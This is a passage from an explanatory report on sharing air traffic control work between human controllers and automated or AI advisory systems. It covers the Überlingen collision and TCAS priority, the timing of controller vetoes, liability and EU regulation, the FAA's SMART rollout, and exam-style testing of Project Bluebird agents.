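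In a 2019 experiment by Di Flumeri and colleagues, which de Rooij describes, the system used professional controllers' brain activity and eye movements to set the level of automation every five minutes. Performance and satisfaction improved, but the system had only two levels, so the automation was often too high or too low. Five minutes is also a long interval for a conflict like the one between A and B. If the system checked just before minute 0, the next check would come at about the time the aircraft lost separation.

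Letting the controller decide what to hand over removes the need for a trigger and keeps the controller in charge. The US Federal Aviation Administration recommends adaptable automation over a fixed level, and a study of 126 controllers reached a similar conclusion. However, making that decision adds work when the controller has no spare capacity. People also tend to keep the interesting tasks, even when a machine would do them better. Willems and Truitt found that controllers may also fail to notice that they have lost awareness.

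If the system decides, the controller may lose track of what the machine is doing. Pilots have had this problem with cockpit automation, and the risk grows with the number of possible levels of automation. De Rooij reports that adaptive automation generally works better for gathering information and carrying out actions than for analysis and decisions. For A and B, this would favour a system that transmits the controller's chosen turn during busy periods over one that suddenly starts choosing the turn itself.

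The most serious risk is that the machine hands flights back when the controller is least able to take them. Suppose a storm closes part of the sector. Pilots ask for new routes, the controller's workload rises, and the machine takes over five flights. The storm then spreads across their routes too. If the machine can't deal with this, it returns the flights to a controller who is even busier than before and has stopped following them. Bad weather can easily make flights too difficult for the machine to keep while also making the controller too busy to take them back.

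Another of de Rooij's experiments suggests why this would be hard. Ten controllers looked for conflicts in simplified still pictures, and the time they took depended mostly on how many aircraft were new to them, not on the total number. Five flights handed back to the controller could therefore be harder to deal with than five the controller had been handling all along. The same problem could arise at ARGOS level 3, where the controller may have to take back flights that are too difficult for the system.

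A safer system would warn the controller early, return flights one at a time, and keep each one separated until the controller accepted it. To do this, the machine would need a simple fallback for conditions it can't otherwise handle, such as holding an aircraft at a level free of other traffic.

### One unit instead of two shares

The opposing view is that the controller and the machine should work as one unit on the same traffic. The coactive design approach of Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues supports this view because it starts from how the partners depend on each other, whereas flight-based allocation tries to minimize those dependencies.

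Today's human teams are closer to the integrated model. The tactical and planning controllers share responsibility for the same flights and divide the work by task. They sit side by side, so each can notice what the other has missed. Dividing the work by flight removes much of this mutual checking. Only one of the six controllers in the first simulation saw working with the machine as teamwork, and de Rooij concludes that the second simulation was also far from genuine teamwork.

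The controller and the software can't fully separate their work. Even when the software kept flights that interact in the same group, controllers still had to check some pairs with one flight from each group. Dividing the aircraft into two groups that don't interact gets harder as the number of aircraft in a sector grows.

The integrated model can bring back the checking that flight-based allocation was meant to remove. If the machine has to consult the controller about every flight, it saves little work. Experienced controllers can also tell a lot from a colleague's tone of voice or gaze, while a machine would have to communicate through explicit messages that take time to read.

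De Rooij favours a hybrid. The machine would control the basic flights by itself. For the complex ones, it would gather and display information, and the controller would make the decisions. De Rooij also suggests reversing the usual order of advice, so that the controller chooses a manoeuvre first and the machine then offers an alternative only if it is clearly better. For example, if the controller is about to turn B 20 degrees right to pass 7.5 miles in front of A, the machine could suggest 10 degrees left, which would leave 8 miles between them with half the turn.

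This arrangement keeps the controller practising the decision and provides a second opinion. It also avoids interrupting a controller who already has a good plan. But it doesn't help a controller who has not noticed the conflict, so it needs a detection aid. De Rooij also warns that controllers could come to rely on the machine to catch their errors and then choose less carefully.

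## Who should decide when human and machine disagree, and how much time is there?

However designers divide the work, the controller's choice of manoeuvre for an aircraft will sometimes differ from the machine's. On 1 July 2002, a passenger jet and a cargo jet collided over Überlingen in southern Germany after a controller told one crew to descend and TCAS issued the same crew a climb instruction. The accident led to a firm rule for the last half-minute before a possible collision, but that rule doesn't cover the preceding minutes, when an AI advisory system would mostly operate.

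### The collision over Überlingen

A Tupolev Tu-154M was carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 with two pilots was taking cargo from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet under the control of the Swiss centre in Zurich, and their tracks crossed at right angles, like those of A and B. The times below come from the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). (The BFU is Germany's air accident investigation bureau.)

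| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:33:24 | A short-term alert warns a controller at the neighbouring Karlsruhe centre, who cannot reach Zurich by phone |
| 21:33:49 | Last moment at which a normal descent would have preserved separation |
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The Zurich controller tells the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet |
| 21:34:56 | The Tupolev starts down; TCAS tells it to climb and tells the Boeing to descend |
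| 21:35:00 | An audible short-term alert sounds in Zurich, and nobody notices it |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction, and the Tupolev's crew acknowledges it |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew reports a TCAS descent, which the controller does not hear |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people |

The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS was saying "climb", but the instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down.

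The controller was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. A delayed Airbus and a faulty phone line took up most of the controller's attention. Maintenance work had put the radar system into a fallback mode, which removed the visual short-term alert and raised the minimum separation from 5 miles to 7. The controller did not know that the visual alert was missing, and nothing on the screen indicated it, so the lack of an alert could be mistaken for the lack of a conflict.

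The BFU named two immediate causes. The controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew flew against its TCAS resolution advisory. The BFU also blamed the centre's staffing and the contradictory rules for using TCAS. According to the BFU, the controller's instruction would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The TCAS resolution advisories would presumably have worked too, if both crews had followed them. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

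### The rule on priority

The guidance before the accident did not settle whether the crew should follow the controller or TCAS. The Tupolev's operations manual ranked the controller above TCAS, while the manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control but also instructed pilots to follow TCAS commands. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, left the choice to the pilot's judgement. The FAA's account of the accident, *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, notes that each crew was following the procedures it had been trained to use.

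In October 2002 the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow a TCAS resolution advisory whatever the controller said before, during or after it, unless doing so would be too dangerous. In 2004 the BFU added that pilots should never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. International rules now give TCAS this priority.

The BFU's argument is mainly about timing, because TCAS issues a command only when other protections have failed and there is no time to discuss it. Above 20,000 feet, TCAS warns the crew about 48 seconds before the closest point of approach and commands a manoeuvre at about 35 seconds, somewhat earlier than at lower levels. The FAA says TCAS was designed on the assumption that pilots will reach a climb or descent rate of 1,500 feet a minute within five seconds.

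The other reason is that the TCAS units in the two aircraft coordinate to select opposite directions, so a crew that disobeys also undermines the other crew's avoidance manoeuvre. TCAS can reverse its commands, but only under strict conditions, including a height difference of more than 100 feet in the new direction. The Tupolev and the Boeing were descending together and never met those conditions. The BFU accepted in principle that pilots should make the final decision, but argued that a pilot "has no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give".

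That argument is much weaker for an advisory about A and B at minute 0. The aircraft are five minutes apart, several manoeuvres would work, and the controller may know of a storm or a pilot's request that the software has no record of. A ground system also wouldn't coordinate its advice with the cockpit unless somebody built it to. TCAS therefore supports giving a machine the final decision when time is very short and the machine coordinates the instructions to both aircraft, but it offers little evidence about earlier decisions.

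### How TCAS changed the controller's job

The National Research Council's 1998 panel found that TCAS, though intended as a backup that worked entirely in the air, had changed the work on the ground. Pilots who followed a TCAS resolution advisory typically changed height by about 600 feet rather than the 300 the manual recommended, and some moved more than 1,000 feet and entered another level. They did not always tell the controller. Some pilots also used the traffic display to keep their own distance from other aircraft, which shifted a little authority from the ground to the cockpit without a deliberate decision to do so.

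These manoeuvres were hard for controllers to follow because a radar screen shows height only as digits beside each aircraft. At Überlingen, the radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds, and the Boeing's descent first appeared on it eight seconds before the collision.

Controllers also couldn't assume that pilots would obey. The panel cited reports that crews ignored or incorrectly followed 30 to 50 per cent of TCAS resolution advisories, and only a minority of the crews that ignored one were obeying a controller instead. It warned that if one aircraft followed the advice and the other did not, "a bad situation could become worse". This happened four years later at Überlingen, where two aircraft collided. The high rate comes from early versions of TCAS that produced many false alerts, so it is poor evidence about pilots today, but a priority rule still depends on pilots following it.

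Under international procedures, a controller should stop directing an aircraft once its pilot reports a TCAS resolution advisory. The Boeing's crew reported its advisory 23 seconds after receiving it, 13 seconds before the collision. The panel and the BFU wanted aircraft to send advisories to the controller's screen automatically. QinetiQ (2007), a British research company, modelled the delays in such a link on a computer and found that an advisory could arrive in time to keep the controller from interfering. The results were preliminary, and QinetiQ assumed that a busy controller would see the message.

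### When is a veto real?

A controller can effectively veto an advisory if there is enough time to judge it and, if it is bad, do something else. The more sharply B turns, the later it can start and still preserve 5 miles of separation from A. A 10-degree left turn must start by 3 minutes 2 seconds (3:02), a 20-degree turn by 4:07, and a 30-degree turn by about 4:28. Each further increase in the angle gains less time. These figures assume that B turns instantly.

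The American government tested how long controllers take to judge an advisory. In *Controller Response to Conflict Resolution Advisory Prototype* (Cardosi, Warner and colleagues, 1992), three controllers took an average of 12.7 seconds to notice the message, read it and decide that it was acceptable. In *Controller Response to Conflict Resolution Advisory* (Cardosi, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues, 1992), which tested improved software with eight controllers in very busy traffic, the average was 17.7 seconds and the range was 3 to 71. The software removed an advisory after 24 seconds unless the situation changed, so some controllers were still deciding when the time ran out.

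The slower controllers made fewer reading errors. In the first test, controllers misread information in 24 of 358 alerts (6.7 per cent), while the error rate in the second test, where controllers were slower, was 2 per cent. The tests differed in too many ways to prove that speed caused the errors, but the difference in error rates is a reason not to use the faster average in a safety calculation.

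After the controller decides, the instruction and readback together take about ten seconds, roughly half of it for the instruction. In *A Methodology for Quantifying Response Times for Deconfliction Actions Through ATC Communications*, Krauth, Gaume and colleagues review measurements in which pilots began their readback after about 0.6 seconds and started a heading change about 17 seconds after the instruction. The readback falls within those 17 seconds, so it adds no delay unless something goes wrong. On average, about 40 seconds pass between the advisory and the turn: 18 for the controller to judge the advisory, 5 to give the instruction and 17 for the pilot to start the turn.

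| Latest time for the step | 10 degrees left | 20 degrees left |
|---|---|---|
| B starts to turn | 3:02 | 4:07 |
| Controller starts to speak | 2:40 | 3:45 |
| Advisory appears, if judging it takes 18 seconds | 2:22 | 3:27 |
| Advisory appears, if judging it takes 30 seconds | 2:10 | 3:15 |
| Advisory appears, if the controller rejects it and finds another manoeuvre of the same size | 1:34 | 2:39 |

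The 30 seconds in the fourth row is close to the slowest 5 per cent of responses in the American tests, according to Krauth and colleagues. The last row adds 48 seconds to the 18-second average, because that is about how long controllers in NASA's blank-screen study took to resolve a conflict the software had shown them. The 48 seconds is probably too pessimistic an estimate for a controller who has been watching the traffic and has just studied the pair, and some of the NASA controllers were in no hurry.

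Suppose the system proposes the 10-degree turn together with the short-term alert, at about 2:53. Only nine seconds remain before B must turn, which is less time than the controller needs to read the message. If the usual 40 seconds pass, B will miss A by 4.5 miles. A 20-degree turn proposed at the same moment leaves 52 seconds for judgement, which is enough to accept it but probably not enough to reject it and find an alternative. If the 20-degree advisory appears at 3:35, the controller has ten seconds. Most controllers in the tests needed longer, so accepting the advisory that quickly would mean accepting it without review. Rejecting it that quickly might be worse, because the conflict would remain unresolved.

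The pilot's response time is the most uncertain part of this estimate. The 17-second average comes mostly from ordinary clearances, and pilots may react faster to an urgent tone. The Tupolev's crew started down as the controller finished speaking. But ICAO's collision-risk models have assumed that a pilot takes 30 seconds to react to a critical instruction. A jet at 480 knots also turns only about one degree a second at a normal angle of bank, so a 20-degree turn needs to begin roughly ten seconds earlier than in the calculation that assumes an instant turn.

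Radio errors occasionally take more time. Cardosi (1993), in *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications*, examined 3,576 clearances and found that pilots asked for a repeat of 1.4 per cent of them. Fewer than 1 per cent of full readbacks contained an error. These rates are low, but if an advisory comes late, a single repeat could use up all the remaining margin.

By these measurements, the 30-second delay that Pérez-Castán and colleagues' tool allows for would not cover even the average chain of 40 seconds.

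### Advisories that allow for the delay

A 2025 method from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore includes the controller's time in the calculation from the start. In *Conflict Detection and Resolution Considering Human–Machine and Air–Ground Interaction*, Chen, Ren and colleagues assume the controller can do only one thing at a time. Each proposed detour has two turns, one off the route and one back towards the sector's exit. For each detour, the software must find three free slots in the controller's schedule, one of 2.76 seconds for the decision and two of 17.74 seconds for the radio exchanges. If another flight has already taken a slot, the software has to move the turn or find a different detour.

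The crew may also turn early or late. The software therefore updates its prediction every five seconds, using rules for ten cases such as an early first turn or a missed second one. To choose among safe detours, it minimises

Z = d − 50r

where d is the delay and r is a robustness index. The index counts how many rings of clear 5-mile grid cells surround the second turning point. A larger r means that the aircraft can miss its turning point by more and still be safe, and with these settings one extra ring counts for as much as 50 seconds of delay.

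Chen and colleagues tested the method in a simulated square sector, 100 miles on each side, with four routes and all the traffic at one level. It resolved every conflict at 60 flights an hour, which they say is twice the highest density in real operations. At 160 flights an hour, its success rate was up to 24.3 per cent lower than that of a version that did not account for the controller's workload. The longest calculation took 1.68 seconds, within the five-second cycle.

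The simulation never made the simpler version wait for a busy controller, so its higher score shows what would be possible if instructions took no human time. The 24.3 per cent gap measures how many solutions are lost when the controller's time is limited. It doesn't show how badly the simpler version would do in a real control room.

The decision time is also very short. Chen and colleagues took it from earlier research on controllers' reactions, but controllers in the American test needed about 18 seconds to read and accept an advisory, roughly six times as long. The three slots add up to about 38 seconds for each detour, which allows at most 94 detours an hour. With 18 seconds to decide, each detour would take 53 seconds and the limit would fall to 67. The approach addresses a weakness in most conflict-resolution software, but its 100 per cent result depends on a simulated controller who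 never rejects a proposal, takes no unrelated radio calls and hands no aircraft to the next sector.

### Four rules for the last word

Requiring the controller's approval for every manoeuvre makes sense when the controller has time to consider it and reject it if necessary. The software in the American tests had no data on storms or restricted airspace, so it could propose a turn into either. It also had no resolution for 53 per cent of the alerts in the second test, so a person had to deal with those. Newer software can search many more options, but it can still lack information that the controller has. The approval rule fails when the controller is busy elsewhere, as at Überlingen, because an unanswered advisory has the same effect as a rejected one.

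The machine could also take over once too little time remains. It did so in the NASA simulation by Homola and colleagues, where the limit was three minutes before loss of separation. For A and B, that limit would fall at 1:53. By the estimate in the table, a controller could still reject a 20-degree turn and replace it as late as 2:39, so the machine would take over about 45 seconds earlier than necessary. But controllers with traffic as heavy as in the NASA simulation would need more time.

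A time limit also gives the machine the conflicts that were hard for it to predict, which in the NASA simulation mostly involved climbing or descending aircraft. Predictions improve as the aircraft get closer, so the machine may handle a late conflict well even if it did not predict it earlier. But the NASA controllers complained about its emergency turns, which suggests that it did not always do so.

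Letting the machine act unless the controller objects helps when the controller is too busy to answer, but it saves no time compared with requiring approval if the controller gets enough time to consider the advisory. With a 30-second window and the same radio and pilot delays, the 20-degree advisory must still appear by 3:15. A ten-second window allows a later advisory, but most controllers could not judge it in that time, so in practice the machine would decide. The system also cannot distinguish a silent controller who agrees from one who has not seen the message.

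A fixed priority avoids this ambiguity by deciding in advance which instruction crews should follow. It suits TCAS, which gives a few simple commands that crews can practise and that the two aircraft coordinate. A designer could extend the ranking by putting TCAS first, the controller second and a ground-based advisory third. Under any fixed priority, crews must follow the highest-ranked source even when it is wrong, unless the rule includes an exception. The exception for TCAS is narrow because a broad one would allow the kind of debate that took place in the Tupolev's cockpit. A ranking also does not determine who is legally responsible for the result.

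These rules can apply in sequence as time runs out, with approval first, then automatic action and finally TCAS. After each change, a person may still be acting on authority that has passed to a machine. At Überlingen, under today's rule, authority would have passed to TCAS at 21:34:56. Seven seconds later, the controller repeated the instruction to descend, not knowing that the crew had received a TCAS advisory to climb.

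## Who is responsible when the machine advises and the human decides?

When TCAS and the controller give conflicting instructions, pilots follow TCAS, but this rule doesn't determine who is responsible for the result. Responsibility is harder to assign with an advisory system because the software works out the manoeuvre, the controller approves it, and other people chose the software, its data and its safety margins.

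### Four meanings of "responsible"

A controller can be responsible for aircraft B's turn by having the task of working it out, the authority to order or refuse it, the ability to judge it in the time available, or the duty to answer for it afterwards. Flemisch, Heesen and colleagues (2012) argue in *Towards a Dynamic Balance Between Humans and Automation* that designers should keep these consistent with one another, so that nobody has more authority than ability or more responsibility than authority.

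When a controller works from a radar screen alone, all four usually belong to the same person. An advisory system separates them.

| Arrangement | Works out B's turn | May refuse it | Can judge it in time | Usually answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection aid only | Controller | Controller | Controller | Controller and employer |
| Advisory at minute 0 | Software | Controller | Controller, with the right information | Controller and employer |
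| Same advisory, nine seconds before B must turn | Software | Controller | Probably nobody | Controller and employer |
| Software controls B, controller supervises | Software | Controller, by taking B back | Controller, if following B | Unsettled |

In the third row, the controller still has the authority to refuse but no longer has time to use it properly. An investigator can easily prove the authority from the log of who pressed the button, but will find it much harder to establish whether that person could have judged the advice.

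### EASA's classes of AI

EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Concept Paper Issue 2* (2024) sorts AI systems partly by how much authority they leave to the person. Its three levels are assistance, human-AI teaming and advanced automation, and they are separate from Sheridan's ten levels and those of ARGOS. Each level has two classes. The last column shows how they apply to A and B.

| Class | What the system does | Human authority | Example |
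|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, assistance | Gathers or analyses information | Full | Marks A and B as a conflict |
| 1B, assistance | Supports a decision | Full | Proposes B 10 degrees left |
| 2A, teaming | Carries out what a person directs | Full | Sends the turn once the controller approves |
| 2B, teaming | Decides and acts under supervision | Partial | Turns B while the controller watches |
| 3A, advanced automation | Decides and acts, and alerts a person if necessary | Limited | Controls B and calls the controller if it can't cope |
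| 3B, advanced automation | Decides and acts without supervision | None | Controls B alone |

ARGOS would span several classes. Its first stage, in which the controller approves each plan, resembles class 2A. The stage in which it controls every flight and alerts the controller to the ones it can't handle resembles 3A.

A controller with "full" authority is allowed to intervene in every decision, but may not be able to do so usefully. The concept paper addresses this partly through requirements that developers should give users clear explanations to help them judge whether a proposal is appropriate, with the right amount of detail and at the right time. Users should be able to ask for more. The system should also monitor whether it is operating within the conditions it was designed for, and warn the user if it is not.

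In November 2025, EASA published its first formal regulatory proposal on AI trustworthiness, which turns much of this guidance into draft specifications. It covers assistance and teaming and leaves advanced automation for later. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to add the general specifications to the rules for individual areas of aviation. Under this approach, a developer has to show both that the system's predictions are accurate and that people can oversee it. But the classes describe a system's design, and the controller's actual influence also depends on traffic. A 1B system in a very busy sector may leave the controller less choice than a 2B system in a quiet one.

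### How far the EU AI Act reaches

Article 14 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems for human oversight. People must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop it. If these requirements applied directly to an advisory system, they would cover most of what a controller needs.

The duty applies to aviation only indirectly. The Act leaves aviation products to the sector's own safety law, and its list of high-risk uses in critical infrastructure includes road traffic but not air traffic. However, it amends the EU's main aviation safety regulation so that the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, into account when it writes new rules on AI safety components. This covers rules for air traffic management, so EASA's proposals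 matter more to a control centre than the Act itself.

"Take into account" is weaker than "apply" and leaves the Commission and EASA room to adapt the duty. That is probably sensible, because a general right to stop the system, for example, could be dangerous if the system is controlling 15 aircraft and nobody is ready to take over.

The amendment also omits a useful requirement in Article 26 of the Act, that organisations using high-risk AI assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 26 is in a different section from Article 14, so the Commission has no duty to carry the requirement over. Aviation law already requires controllers to be licensed and trained, which partly overlaps with Article 26, but a licence doesn't guarantee that a controller has enough time or staff to oversee a particular tool.

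### From negligence to defectiveness

Contissa (2011) wrote in a working paper for the European University Institute that liability in air traffic management fell mainly on operators, and expected automation to change this rapidly. The institute and the Italian consultancy Deep Blue examined the problem in the ALIAS project. The *ALIAS Final Project Report* addresses how to divide liability for a failure among individual operators, service providers and technology producers.

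The Legal Case is a method for finding and addressing liability problems in automated air traffic systems. According to *The legal case* (Sartor, Contissa and colleagues, 2013), a legal analyst can use the method within a development team before a system enters service, or with accident investigators afterwards. Early use is more valuable because the developers can still change the design.

Maastricht applied the method to ARGOS, with help from Deep Blue. According to Hendrickx, who was in charge of developing the centre's systems, liability is expected to shift from operators to organisations and producers, and its grounds from negligence to defectiveness.

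To decide whether a controller was negligent, a court asks whether they took as much care as a competent controller would have taken in the same situation. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, so its producer can be liable even if every engineer was careful.

The 5-degree turn for B that fails in an unexpected tailwind shows the difference. If the controller accepted it and the display did not show the assumed wind, it is hard to call the controller negligent. It makes more sense to ask why the software proposed a turn with so little margin. ARGOS would not propose it, because the turn is expected to leave a gap of only 5.4 miles. Under Hendrickx's requirements, the minimum gap is wider for conflicts further ahead, and if that gap grows steadily with time, it is about 7 miles for this conflict. Whoever sets that margin makes a safety decision that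 affects every advisory and that no controller can redo in half a minute.

A 2024 directive makes EU law on defective products fit this analysis better by expressly treating software, including AI, as a product. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. The directive covers death, injury and damage to property, so a loss of separation that causes none of these would not lead to a claim.

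The forecast for ARGOS still needs caution. Hendrickx gives it in two lines on a slide, without the legal reasoning, and no court has tested it. Deep Blue also helped develop the method it was applying. Maastricht is developing the prototype itself, so it could be both the system's user and at least partly its producer.

### The person who clicks "accept"

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that blame for a failure in an automated system may fall on a person who had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the nearest operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

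An advisory system makes it easy to blame the controller. The log shows the exact second the controller accepted a recommended turn, but may not show that four other pairs of aircraft needed attention or that the wind data were an hour old. Rejecting the advice also carries a risk. If the controller's own solution fails, an investigator will ask why the controller overruled correct advice. A controller who fears that question may accept doubtful advice because following the system seems easier to defend.

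Elish and the ARGOS study may both be right, because they concern different consequences. Civil courts decide who pays, and that is usually an insured organisation. Prosecutors, employers and licensing authorities can still act against individuals. In 2007, a Swiss court found four employees of the company that ran the Zurich centre guilty of negligent homicide over the Überlingen collision. In 2010, in a product liability case over the same accident, a Barcelona court found TCAS defective and awarded about $10.5 million for 30 of the deaths.

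The Barcelona judgment also shows that liability can depend on a product's instructions. The families won because the pilot's guide had failed to state clearly that TCAS commands take priority over a controller's instructions. They did not prove their two claims about the TCAS software. A producer of advisory software could respond by writing in the manual that the controller must verify every proposal. That instruction would be clear, but it could also move blame back to a controller who had no time to follow it.

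IFATCA's policy is that controllers' legal responsibilities must be clear when they work with automated systems. This seems a minimum, since a rule can be clear and still unfair. A fairer rule would base a controller's liability on what they could realistically have checked, and require the organisation to show that they had enough time and information to do so.

Hendrickx describes a strategy that could avoid some of this. Maastricht chose to automate fully in simple conditions first and expand from there, to skip a stage in which operators only monitor highly automated decisions. If the machine openly controls the basic flights, the controller doesn't have to click "accept" on its decisions, which would make them look like the controller's own. This works only if the controller is also no longer responsible for those flights. In the simulations of flight-based allocation, the controller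 was still responsible for them.

### SMART and the final say

The FAA's SMART tool, which began operating around Washington on 21 September 2026, raises some of these questions in daily use, although it relieves congestion rather than resolving conflicts like the one between A and B. It combines about 200 streams of data on matters such as weather, traffic and staffing to predict where demand will exceed capacity. The FAA uses "conflicts" here to mean clashes between schedules, routes and capacity. Ryan reports that the supplier, Air Space Intelligence, won the wider 12-year, $875 million contract in June.

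The FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes the tool as a planning layer that works alongside existing systems, and states that controllers remain responsible for separation. In *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*, Pope (2026) reports that specialists at a SMART centre in Washington review the data and send recommendations to the FAA's national command centre in Virginia. The command centre forwards them to the facilities concerned, where local managers decide whether to act on them.

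*Concerns fly as AI is integrated into air traffic control* (Klawans, 2026) instead gives controllers the final say, quoting a New York Times report that these are recommendations "controllers can choose to heed or ignore". If local managers decide, a controller may have to work with a traffic plan that someone else accepted. For example, a manager might approve a plan that sends ten flights around a storm and into a neighbouring sector, where the controller must keep them apart but had no part in choosing the plan. Lawmakers have asked the FAA whether controllers can override a recommendation after local leadership has accepted it.

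The FAA's published case for SMART relies mainly on early results. By 10 November, when the FAA announced the tool's extension to all 22 en-route centres, SMART had helped reroute 180 flights at three busy airports, or between three and four a day. The reroutes saved an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. These figures suggest the recommendations were useful for those flights, but they don't show how many recommendations managers rejected or how the reroutes affected other traffic and controllers' workload. Ryan notes that the announcement did not address lawmakers' questions about testing and training.

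The timing also weakens the case. Lawmakers understood that a 90-day evaluation would come before nationwide use, but the FAA announced the extension on day 50.

### The union and the lawmakers

The National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA), the American controllers' union, did not oppose the idea of SMART. Its president, Nick Daniels, said in April that the country had lacked a system to help manage the airspace "before the day even begins". AVweb's *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September* quotes the firm limit he set: "Humans will separate airplanes." He added that people would be responsible for human lives.

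By September the union was objecting to the process, telling the magazine FLYING that it "has not been involved in the design, testing, or implementation" of the program (Daleo, 2026, *FAA's Rollout of SMART AI System Left Out ATC Union*). NATCA (2009) had raised the same grievance in testimony to Congress about an earlier modernisation programme, citing federal auditors who had said that involving controllers prevents cost overruns and delays. The union has an obvious interest in being involved, but the auditors did not share that interest. According to Hendrickx, controllers at Maastricht took part in ARGOS from the start.

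The FAA could reply that traffic managers are the main users of SMART and that a controller's duties have not changed. That would justify giving controllers less training than an advisory system would require, but they should still take part in testing because they are the most likely to notice when a reroute has made a sector harder to work.

Representative Don Beyer, whose district includes Reagan National Airport, called on the FAA to suspend the tool the day it launched. One reason, according to the Office of Rep. Don Beyer's *Beyer Calls For Suspension Of AI System Deployed By FAA* (2026), was that he had heard controllers had received no training on it. He wanted controllers' feedback and independent stress tests first. *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026) reports that talking with the FAA's administrator later eased some of his worries.

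On 9 October more than two dozen lawmakers sent the FAA a letter asking it to pause SMART (Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez, 2026). They asked whether the FAA had completed a formal safety risk assessment, whether it had skipped any review steps to meet the launch date, and how the tool performs in severe weather or with degraded data. They also asked how much weight staff should give its recommendations and how the FAA records overrides. They cited research on automation bias, particularly among overworked people, and pointed to the shortage of controllers.

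A White House memorandum treats AI in "traffic control systems" as high-impact, which requires testing before deployment, an impact assessment with independent review, and adequate training for operators. The lawmakers asked whether the Department of Transportation had put SMART in that category or waived any of the requirements. The FAA describes SMART as a planning layer, which might support a less strict classification. But if a tool is exempted from these requirements because a person makes the final decision, that person becomes the main safeguard and needs the training even more.

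Two weeks after the nationwide extension, 24 House Democrats wrote again. According to *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026), they had still not received "any substantive information proving the system was properly validated". They asked what data the FAA had used for validation and how air traffic control would continue if the software failed. They also raised reports of possible retaliation against employees who had questioned the pace of deployment. If those reports are accurate, they matter here because a person's right to reject a machine's advice means little if it is risky to raise concerns about the machine.

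The letter mentioned a nationwide ground stop on 13 November, three days after the extension. The FAA has ruled out SMART as a cause of the telecommunications failure behind the stop, because the tool does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. For the same reason, a software fault in SMART is unlikely to directly cause a loss of separation. But if managers accept a poor recommendation, controllers can still receive extra traffic in a sector that is already full.

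## How can a machine, and a human working with it, be tested for their roles?

The lawmakers who questioned SMART wanted evidence that the FAA had validated it. Validating a tool that advises people means testing both how well the machine does its share of the work and how well a person does with its help. Researchers have made more progress on testing machines, partly by giving them the exams that trainee controllers take.

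### A trainee's exam for machines

Project Bluebird is a partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter that develops AI agents to control simulated traffic. Carvell and colleagues tested two of its agents, the rule-based Hawk and the optimiser Falcon, against NATS's basic course. Human trainees spend five months on it and work through about 30 practice exercises in a fictional sector called Medway.

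The team adapted the course over a year of workshops with controllers and instructors. Developers could run the practice exercises as often as they liked but did not see the exam exercises. Each agent then completed three 30-minute exam runs while an instructor graded each competency as fully, mostly, partly or not achieved. A certified assessor read the reports and gave an overall grade for each competency. A candidate passes only if every competency is satisfactory, but there is no fixed pass mark.

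| Competency | What it covers | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Keeping aircraft apart, and ensuring that they stay apart without further instructions | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling | Accurate turns, timely climbs and descents | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Preparing for traffic that will interact later | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
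| Coordination | Delivering aircraft to the next sector as agreed | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Communication | Phraseology, pilots' requests, managing the radio | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Human factors | Attitude to training, resilience after mistakes | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The agents sent instructions through a software interface, so they never had to speak to pilots or understand their speech. The exam also covered only part of coordination. The exercises fixed each flight's exit conditions in advance, so the agents did not have to negotiate them with a neighbouring sector.

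According to the assessor's comments, both agents kept aircraft separated throughout, but both failed on safety. For Hawk, the assessor listed one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation. A count of losses of separation would have given both agents a perfect score, and 90 minutes is too short for that count to be very informative. A machine that lost separation twice an hour on average would have a 5 per cent chance of completing the three runs without a loss.

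Hawk improved after its developers used the instructors' comments to make it find conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance. It missed agreed exit levels three times in January, but in August every aircraft reached its level. However, *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes only three exam exercises, so Hawk probably faced the same ones both times, and some of the improvement may be specific to them. The paper describes Hawk as close to a passing grade. Hawk passed three of the four competencies but failed the most important one.

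To find out whether instructors grade consistently, Carvell and colleagues ran a separate test with 19 scenarios of about 30 minutes, some controlled by trainees and some by agents. At least seven instructors graded each one independently. The average rank correlation between two instructors (Spearman's ρ) was 0.59, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Kendall's W, which measures agreement across the whole group, was 0.64. These are nearly the same finding, since with seven judges

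ρ = (7W − 1) / 6 = 0.58

Both figures were well above those from randomly shuffled scores. The researchers call the agreement strong, but at 0.59, two instructors could still often grade the same run differently. More usefully, instructors were about as consistent when grading machines as when grading trainees, so the same people can reasonably compare the two.

### An agent that plans several steps ahead

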